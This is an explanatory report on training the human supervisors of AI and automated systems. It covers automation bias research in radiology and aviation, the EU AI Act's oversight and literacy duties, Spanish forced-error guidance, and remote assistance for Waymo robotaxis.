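# Training the human supervisors of AI systems: cognitive ergonomics and ethical decision-making

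## What does the supervisor of an AI system do, and how does judgement fail?

The human supervisor of an AI system monitors a system run by AI or other automation, checks its output, can step in, and is responsible for the result. Supervisors include control-room staff in chemical plants, remote operators of driverless vehicles and drones, radiologists who read scans alongside diagnostic software and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little prompting. Here, "AI-supervised system" means a system that AI runs and a person supervises.

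Training for this work draws on cognitive ergonomics, the discipline of fitting tasks, displays, schedules and training to human perception, attention, memory and decision-making. The main difficulty, which predates modern AI, is that automation usually works well, so people check it less, but the supervisor is there for the times it fails. Some failures also call for ethical judgement, such as when an output is accurate enough but treats somebody unfairly.

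### Four tasks

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. For training, it helps to divide the job into four parts. A supervisor monitors the system, verifies its output against independent information before acting on it, intervenes where necessary, and answers for the outcome.

| Task | Control room | Radiology reading room | Oversight of an AI agent |
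|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Watch pressures and temperatures while the controller holds them on target | Notice which scans the software flags, and how often | Follow the agent's log of steps |
| Verify | Compare an odd reading with a separately wired instrument | Read the scan before accepting the software's finding | Open the file or rerun the test that the agent reports as finished |
| Intervene | Take manual control or shut the process down | Overrule the finding or call a colleague | Stop the run, withdraw access, undo a change |
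| Answer for the outcome | Account for the shutdown, or for the lack of one | Sign the report on which treatment depends | Take responsibility for the work before whoever asked for it |

The four tasks can be split among several people. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. Drift shows up only over weeks of cases, so someone reading a single night's scans can't see it.

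Intervention has two preconditions in their account: the supervisor must understand enough to recognise that something needs doing, and must have the control to do it. An organisation that hands someone the responsibility without the control gets only an illusion of oversight, and no amount of training repairs that. (EU law makes human oversight a duty for high-risk systems.)

### The vocabulary, on one night shift

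The same hospital example illustrates the basic terms. A radiologist is working alone at three in the morning with software that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability.

The software is a *decision aid*, which is automation that raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. If the software misses a small bleed on a scan and the radiologist passes the scan as clear, she has made an *omission error*, which means failing to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the software marks a harmless calcification as blood and she calls the surgeon, she has made a *commission error*, which means following a wrong recommendation. Both errors come from *automation bias*, the habit of relying on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself.

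*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. A radiologist can be complacent all night without causing harm if the software happens to get every scan right. She should aim for *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A radiologist who dislikes the software and dismisses its correct alarms also fails to meet that standard, a pattern researchers call algorithm aversion.

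*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, she may know that this patient is getting worse and that four more are about to come up from the scanner downstairs. *Mental workload* is the share of her limited mental capacity that a task takes up, and each phone call adds to it.

The hospital might try to prepare her for all this. It could let her experience the software failing during practice (*failure exposure*), or test her by placing known errors among her real or simulated cases (*seeded errors*). It could also teach her how such systems work, where they fail and how to evaluate their output (*AI literacy training*). *Transfer* refers to whether any of this carries over to new cases or to real work.

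Not every mistake made with a decision aid is automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that the term applies only when the person had access to evidence against the machine's output. They also exclude errors by people whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. For example, if scans arrive faster than anyone could read them, the fault lies with the staffing.

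### What automation takes over, and what it leaves

Automation can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The CT software might collect the images, calculate the probability of a bleed, recommend a call to the surgeon, or page the surgeon itself. A designer can automate any of these stages without the others, and the choice affects how people err. Jovchevski and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, report that automation bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. An AI agent often covers all four stages. A practitioner's essay, *AI and the ironies of automation*, describes the usual arrangement as one in which agents do the work while a human operator monitors them and may intervene if anything goes wrong.

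The essay takes its title from *Ironies of Automation*, in which Bainbridge (1983) asked what is left for the operator of a plant that mostly runs itself. She argued that designers, who regard people as unreliable, automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These include rare and difficult tasks, which the operator must now do without the daily practice that once prepared people for them.

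She describes how operators lose several kinds of ability, starting with manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Such skills decay without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Takeover is a bad time to rely on a novice, because something has probably already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

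Knowledge of the process suffers in a similar way, because people more easily recall what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this.

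The operator's remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would, in her view, be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

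This argument comes mostly from the industrial psychology of the time, and some parts carry over to AI better than others. A radiologist who still reads every scan keeps practising, but a person who watches an agent write software may not. Even in medicine, there is some direct evidence of lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas (bowel growths that can turn cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. The study compared detection rates before and after the change, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the fall.

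*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that specialists tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability to remove or control, when it is an asset that few of their own solutions could work without. Bainbridge held a similar view. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. A course that taught supervisors only to follow a checking procedure would repeat the mistake.

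### Complacency, bias and attention

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, treating complacency mainly as poor monitoring and automation bias as poor decision-making. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The radiologist on the phone attends to the call and gives less attention to the scans that the software has passed, because they seem not to need her. This saves effort and does no harm as long as the software is right. When the software has missed a bleed, the same inattention produces an omission error. A commission error can start when a highlighted region draws her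 eye and she only glances at the evidence around it. In their model, the outcome depends on the combination of the person, the situation and the properties of the automation.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. It is weak when someone follows the machine without consulting evidence within easy reach, and strong when someone knows of contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. The difference also matters for blame. Their example of the strong kind comes from the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile crews acted on the system's threat classifications although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. Other cases are harder to classify. In a 1992 flight-simulator experiment they also describe, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on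 fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Some of the 75% may never have looked at the other instruments, and others may have looked without taking in what they saw.

Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias, because a 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss also found it in people who had only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms with computer support. Two other explanations are that people save effort wherever they can and that they trust machines too much. The evidence for excessive trust is mixed. In one experiment, the belief that computers make better decisions correlated only weakly with commission errors, and the researchers thought vigilance and effort mattered more once the relevant information became harder to access.

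Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These conclusions should concern anyone who designs a course, but they do not show that training is pointless. They summarise the experiments available by 2010, and training that fails to prevent an error may still make it less frequent.

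### What happens when the aid is wrong

The best-known measurement of the problem in AI-aided medicine comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. They graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested grade was correct on all of the first ten mammograms, a practice set, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

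| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These enormous differences need careful interpretation. The radiologists had the aid for every reading, so the study compares good advice with bad advice and does not show how they would have graded the 12 difficult images alone. Some of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The aid was also simulated, and its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the main set. Finally, the radiologists could learn from the ten practice cases that the aid was reliable, which is the opposite of failure exposure.

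An eye-tracking study from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, removes two of these doubts because it used a commercial product and included unaided readings. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes the participants as ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's NHS, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the cases without AI first and with it six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers (about ten) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it.

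Readers' eye movements changed far less than their decisions. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small reductions seem unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in detection by themselves.

Surprisingly, in the 14 cases where the software marked something harmless, readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. On one normal mammogram with three such marks, six of the ten readers flagged a false finding unaided, but only two did with the marks in view. Part of this improvement may have come from the order of the rounds. The unaided round always came first, and if readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers as well as cleared more healthy women. The study design cannot rule this out. With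 only ten readers and a test set full of software errors, this is also a pilot study, as the researchers describe it.

Neither experiment measures whether AI support does more harm than good overall. Trials with an ordinary mix of cases are better suited to that question, and their results are more favourable. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. RSNA (2025), which publishes *Radiology*, reported on another eye-tracking study in which AI support improved accuracy and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The same shift in attention plausibly causes the harm when the software fails to flag a cancer.

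People do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had roughly twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the software raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

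### What experience protects against

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it. The very experienced radiologists still misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They resisted wrong suggestions best when the suggested grade was too high, scoring 1.2 on the researchers' measure of bias in that direction, against 4.0 for the inexperienced radiologists.

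A study of brain scans fits this pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI, which raised false alarms in some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the false-alarm cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

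Experience seems to help less when the software fails to raise an alarm. The Nottingham readers had long careers and still missed the cancers that the AI missed. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a similar result from aviation, a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. A false alarm directs an expert to a particular spot, which she can examine and recognise as harmless. When an alarm is missing, she finds the problem only if she keeps searching as though the software were not there.

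An experiment from October 2026 supports this reading, at least indirectly, because it removed the need to search for findings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases as written reports that already described the imaging findings. Each report included an AI risk estimate that was either right or deliberately wrong. Wrong estimates cut the share of correct management decisions among early-stage residents from 77.3% to 45.3%. Advanced residents weighed the written evidence correctly despite the wrong estimates. Their share fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%, and they held firm even when the AI rated a malignant case too low.

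All ten advanced participants were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a dedicated rotation in breast radiology, so the study cannot separate the effects of that training and the extra years.

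## What training do laws and sector rules require?

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest legal duty to prepare people for supervising AI. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, which use them in their own work. A company that sells scan-reading software is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. Apart from outright bans, the strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems. The Commission's examples include safety components in transport, robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications.

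An organisation can't take an AI system out of the high-risk class by putting a person in charge of it. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Commission's draft guidelines take this position because human involvement does not change what a system is for. Oversight is one of the conditions a high-risk system has to meet.

### What supervisors must be able to do

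Article 14 binds providers. In the version of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people in charge to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
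- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Most of the list concerns monitoring and intervening, and it largely omits verification. A supervisor could understand the system, read its output correctly and have a stop button within reach without comparing the output with independent information. The list does not expressly guarantee her the time or the data to make that comparison.

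The exception is remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This waiver is significant because a false match in those areas can seriously harm the person concerned.

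The wording on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The text allows both a narrow and a strict reading. On the narrow reading, a provider could comply by printing a warning on the screen, and supervisors might go on accepting the same errors. The strict reading would start from the requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a design whose supervisors routinely miss its errors would fail that requirement.

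### Who may do the job

The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Authority and support correspond to the precondition that Gaube and colleagues called control. A hospital that trained a radiologist well but did not let her overrule the software would break this rule. Article 26 also lists competence separately from training, which suggests that a deployer has to consider whether the person can do the work, not just whether they attended a course. However, it sets no syllabus, minimum hours, examination or interval for refresher courses.

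Deployers' other duties imply some of the training content. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for using the system and monitor how it operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Someone has to recognise these situations, so sensible training would cover the instructions for use, the signs of a serious problem and the people to notify. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and they can use these to review how supervisors behaved. They remain free to organise the work, so two hospitals could prepare their staff for the same software in very different ways.

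### What changed in July 2026

The general duty of AI literacy in Article 4 covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but are explicitly not required to guarantee any specific level in any individual.

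According to the preamble, the change was made because stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and because data indicated that it added a compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) classifies the new duty as an obligation of means, as opposed to a purely voluntary one, so an organisation has to make an effort but does not have to achieve a result. A firm that does nothing breaks the law, but one that runs a sensible course has probably complied even if its staff learn little. The amendment does not depend on whether such courses help people catch errors, which is an empirical question.

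Article 4 requires organisations to consider the people on whom they will use an AI system, as well as the knowledge and experience of their own staff. Considering the people affected involves ethical judgement, so a course for benefits officers should deal with applicants and how a wrong decision affects them. The article contains nothing more on ethics, but the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives.

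The European Union postponed Articles 14 and 26 without amending them. According to the preamble, the reasons were late standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Only Article 4, the least demanding of the three articles, therefore applies in December 2026.

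Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates, because the duties cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an old model under this exemption. For example, if a private hospital uses diagnostic software that counts as a high-risk medical product, and the model came out in 2027, Article 26 would not oblige the hospital to assign trained supervisors to it in 2029 unless the design had changed significantly. Vendors do update AI software, so the exemption may not last long in practice. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

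### Products with their own safety rules

For products listed in Section B of Annex I, the AI Act leaves almost everything to sector legislation. This group already included aircraft and motor vehicles, and the Omnibus added machinery. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI systems classified as high-risk because of these products, and Articles 4, 14 and 26 are not among them.

Parts of the Act still apply to these sectors indirectly, but usually without the duty to train supervisors. For machinery, the Commission must write new health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and four further articles on matters such as quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 26. Similarly, when the Commission adopts certain rules on AI safety components in aviation, it must take the design requirements into account,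 but the deployer's duties are in a different part of the Act. Other law on workplace or aviation safety may well require training, but the AI Act itself contains little about how airline pilots or remote supervisors of driverless vehicles must train. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover the operators of autonomous weapons either.

For medical devices and other products in Section A, the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the product legislation already gives equal or better protection. That range includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A future exemption could therefore relieve the maker of a diagnostic aid of some duties to design for oversight, but the hospital would still have to find a competent and trained supervisor.

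### What the guidance adds

Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. The Omnibus extended the Commission's task to include guidelines on Article 26, which could eventually help define "competence" and "training".

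A European standard on human oversight is also being drafted. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English draft, prEN 18229-3, in September 2026. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft provides terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is aimed mainly at organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. It seems more likely to help a software company design an override function than a hospital plan a training day.

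The most concrete advice on training comes from Spain. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, published a non-binding guideline on human oversight, which it last revised in December 2025 and plans to update in the light of the Omnibus. It recommends training plans for everyone who interacts with a high-risk system, on three subjects:

- the design measures that the developers took to meet the AI Act;
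- the use of the monitoring interface;
- the governance system, including risk management.

An evaluation should check that people have learned the material. In the guideline's example of a smart insulin pump, the evaluation is continuous, the plan also covers patients, and the organisers pay special attention to new versions of the software or its data.

Much of this syllabus is about compliance and procedure. Supervisors practise finding errors through a separate measure, which AESIA calls a *forced error mode*. The provider deliberately builds in a function that produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise. With the insulin pump, the system might propose an inappropriate dose on the basis of abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another example,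 the system proposes an amount of financial aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it.

This is another term for a seeded error, and it is the only measure in any of these texts that directly tests whether a supervisor catches the system's mistakes. AESIA restricts it to test environments, since a deliberate error in live operation could cause a real one. That precaution is sensible, but supervisors who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than they would on a night shift with real patients waiting.

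AESIA also recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many of them, and that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. Those records would show how often supervisors overrule the system. Counting the errors supervisors let through would also require someone to establish the right answers, which are known in advance in a forced-error exercise.

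### Is there a standard for catching errors?

| Rule | Who must be trained | Required content | Required hours or test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf | AI literacy suited to their background, the setting and the people affected | None, and no guaranteed level | Applies, with the new wording |
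| AI Act, Article 14(4) | No direct training duty; providers must enable supervisors to oversee the system | The five abilities listed above | None | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | The two or more people who confirm a biometric match | Unspecified | No hours or test; two separate confirmations of each match | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | People whom a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system | Unspecified | None | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
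| Machinery rules under the Omnibus | Nobody named in the Commission's mandate | Design requirements, including human oversight | None in the mandate | Commission's additions to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| AESIA guideline | Everyone who interacts with a high-risk system | Design measures, interface, governance and risk management | Evaluation and forced-error exercises, without a pass mark | Non-binding |

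None of these rules sets a minimum share of the system's errors that a supervisor must catch. AESIA's advice comes closest, because a deployer that followed it would at least have figures on how many errors its supervisors catch. But the advice does not specify how many forced errors a doctor should face, how many she may miss, or what should happen if she misses too many.

There are good reasons not to set a single acceptable miss rate in a general law. A rate that is acceptable for a program that sorts job applications would be far too high for an insulin pump, and the measured rate depends as much on the difficulty of the test cases as on the supervisor's skill. Sector regulators or hospitals could set their own thresholds, though setting one well is difficult.

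Still, Article 26 is hard to apply in just the cases where it matters, because it sets no level of performance that counts as competent. In the Nottingham study, experienced screening readers working with AI on an unusually hard test set mostly failed to catch the cancers that the software had missed. If they worked in an EU hospital, their employer could show strong evidence of their training and authority, but it would be debatable whether they were competent to oversee that particular software.

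## What should a training programme for supervisors teach?

The law requires supervisors to be competent but doesn't define competence, so course designers have to work out from the job itself what supervisors must be able to do. They usually use *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, think and decide while they work. It can show how a good supervisor knows what to answer when a vehicle sends a request, whereas an ordinary job description would list only the action, such as "respond to requests from vehicles".

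### Deriving a syllabus from the job

The analyst watches skilled supervisors at work and then interviews them, preferably about real cases that went badly or nearly did, because people describing their work in general terms tend to recite the official procedure. *CTA in Effect Report* (Simons and Richards, 2023) lists many such methods, used in fields from child welfare to petrochemical engineering. In the critical decision method, the interviewer takes an expert back through a difficult incident and asks at each turning point what they saw, what they expected and what else they considered. The analyst can then fill in a cognitive demands table, which sets out each difficult decision with the cues experts use and the mistakes novices make.

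The course designer turns each row into an objective, an exercise and a test. Global Cognition, a research and training organisation, recommends building the exercises from the incidents the experts described, since these already contain realistic difficulties. Fairly few studies have compared courses built this way with other courses. They suggest a large average advantage, although it varies a lot with the method and setting.

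The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case that suits the method well. On 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though there was no crash.

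The agent must decide whether the bus is signalling, and the cues are its strobing red lights and two extended stop arms. The likely error is less clear, because the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and the agent may have inferred from them that the bus had finished. The agent may also have glanced too briefly, had a poor picture or misunderstood "active signals". A course could address misreading the traffic and glancing too briefly, but a poor picture calls for better equipment and an ambiguous prompt for better wording.

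Suppose the problem was that the agent only glanced at the picture. The objective might then be that, when shown a live picture of a stopped bus, the agent checks the lights and the stop arms before answering, and keeps the car where it is if neither is clearly visible. The exercise would use clips of buses in different states, some with traffic passing them, and the test would use new clips.

Training cannot fix much of the trouble in Austin, because better answers from agents help only when the car sends them a request. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 over such incidents, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a further query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026.

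Cognitive task analysis also needs experts, and new jobs have few. *Analyzing the remote operation task* (2024) describes remote operation of automated vehicles as a profession whose requirements nobody properly knows yet, and proposes inferring the skills from the demands of the traffic environment. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs* deduces the remote operator's duties from what companies expect of people in similar jobs, the safety drivers and assistants who ride in test vehicles.

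*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a study in which nine experts imagined themselves as remote operators. They mapped what the vehicle and the operator each do, from self-driving to remote operation and back, and then evaluated 57 items of information that a display might show. The study's purpose was to design a screen, but a course designer could use the same map as a first list of cues to teach.

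Lists like these are educated guesses that should change as incidents accumulate. Experts also miss things. Interviews with the readers in the Nottingham mammography study, for instance, would reveal little about how to find the cancers that both they and the software missed. That information has to come from incident records and results from seeded errors.

### What published frameworks cover

There is a detailed competence framework for one related job, remote driving. *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation* (Maag, Gary and Neukum, 2025) recommends that remote drivers in Germany be at least 21, hold the right licence and have three years of driving experience. Their training should cover every driving task that can occur, and someone who did not teach the course should test them on theory and practice. They should also drive real vehicles regularly to keep up their skills, and their permits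 should expire after five years at most. These recommendations are based on interviews with 19 experts, a comparison with the rules for other drivers, and a workshop, because the researchers found hardly any scientific literature on the subject.

Many remote supervisors provide only *remote assistance*, which is information or advice that the vehicle's own software acts on. They do not drive at all. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes an EU rule on fully automated vehicles which states that the "remote intervention operator" shall not drive the vehicle. A lane-keeping exam would be a poor test of whether such a person can correctly interpret what a school bus is doing.

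In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its training includes coursework, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments. The reply doesn't specify which errors trainees practise on or what counts as a pass. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) describes tests for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which help select staff but don't train them.

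According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), operator qualifications varied significantly between the autonomous vehicle companies, and none disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. A course designer would need that figure to judge how much practice the job provides and which skills will require refreshers.

More general frameworks describe the work without prescribing a syllabus. *Understanding teleoperation* (Nick, Damm and colleagues, 2025) uses models of information processing, situation awareness and occupational stress to describe the mental demands on remote operators. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight, which a course could adopt as successive standards. In the first, the supervisor takes over safely when the system fails or reaches its limits. In the second,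 she also finds errors and decides correctly whether to override them. In the third, she intervenes selectively enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

### Why learning the controls is not enough

Barnett, a US Army researcher, complained in *Training People to Use Automation* that training often explains the controls and displays but not how best to use the automation. The paper is expert opinion, and its latest references date from 2003, but the complaint still makes sense.

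Supervisors need to learn when to rely on a system as well as how to operate it. The Austin agent evidently knew how to answer a prompt, but knowing the controls doesn't tell a supervisor whether she should accept an output. That depends on how likely the output is to be wrong in the particular case, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and whether she has time to check. Because a screen can look much the same when the output is right and when it is wrong, trainees need to judge many outputs, good and bad, and find out afterwards which were which.

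Ordinary practice can even teach the wrong lesson. Barnett warns that trainees who never see the automation malfunction may become complacent, while those who already dislike it may treat an early fault as proof that they were right. He also recounts how a military commander with little training on a digital command system kept using paper maps until his unit moved beyond the area they covered. He became willing to use the system when he saw that it had the maps he needed.

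### Seven areas of content

The frameworks, the law and the incident reports together suggest seven areas for a syllabus, although the support for each is different.

Trainees need to know the *limits and failure modes* of their particular system well enough to predict which cases it will handle badly, and general knowledge of AI is too vague for this. A robotaxi supervisor should know that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) attributes this to the loss of traffic lights. Software updates make such knowledge outdated, but trainees shouldn't assume that an update has fixed a fault. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more school-bus violations after Waymo's November 2025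 update. The case for teaching this material rests on expert opinion and on law, since the AI Act will require providers to enable such understanding.

*Monitoring when no alarm sounds* means looking for problems that the system has not reported. The trainee must know what a normal situation looks like and notice departures from it. This is difficult in remote assistance because agents mostly wait for requests. If a car passes a school bus without requesting help, perhaps no agent will see it. An employer that wants monitoring has to give somebody the camera feeds and the time to watch them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, so they could not have watched every vehicle closely. This area belongs in the programme because experiments show that even experienced people make omission errors, although the experiments do not establish how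 to prevent them.

For *verification*, the trainee must know where to find independent evidence and look at it. The experiments with mammograms and engine-fire checklists support this. The Austin case is a real incident that points the same way, though there is not yet an official finding about its cause. Agents may also assume that the vehicle will catch a bad answer. Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora, for example, told the senator that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. The office thinks an NTSB investigation into a Waymo incident casts doubt on the companies' claim. A course should teach agents to answer as though nothing will correct their mistakes.

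*Intervention and manual fallback* requires the trainee to choose an action the system permits and carry it out properly. For a remote driver, this means steering and braking. Waymo's staff do much less. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some of them can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but had never done so outside training.

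People gradually lose a skill like that when they stop practising it. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people who stop using a skill lose half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, but take about 13 months to lose half of their gains in speed. If supervisors follow the same pattern, one who is out of practice could act quickly but make the wrong decision. The case for this area of training therefore rests on experiments about skill decay and on the AI Act's requirement that supervisors be able to intervene.

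Supervisors also have to recognise their own overload and fatigue and ask for relief in time. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants handled routine remote-assistance tasks, sometimes alongside a second task. They took longer to finish when they had the second task, but reacted to new requests just as quickly. A prompt reaction is therefore poor evidence that somebody is coping, and trainees need to watch for other signs, such as requests that take unusually long to resolve.

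Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, complete fatigue training and can report fatigue without penalty. May Mobility has its agents confirm before every shift that they are rested and sober, but this check can't detect tiredness that sets in later. Experiments show that extra load slows people down, but the idea that training can teach them to notice this slowing in themselves is, so far, mostly an expert assumption.

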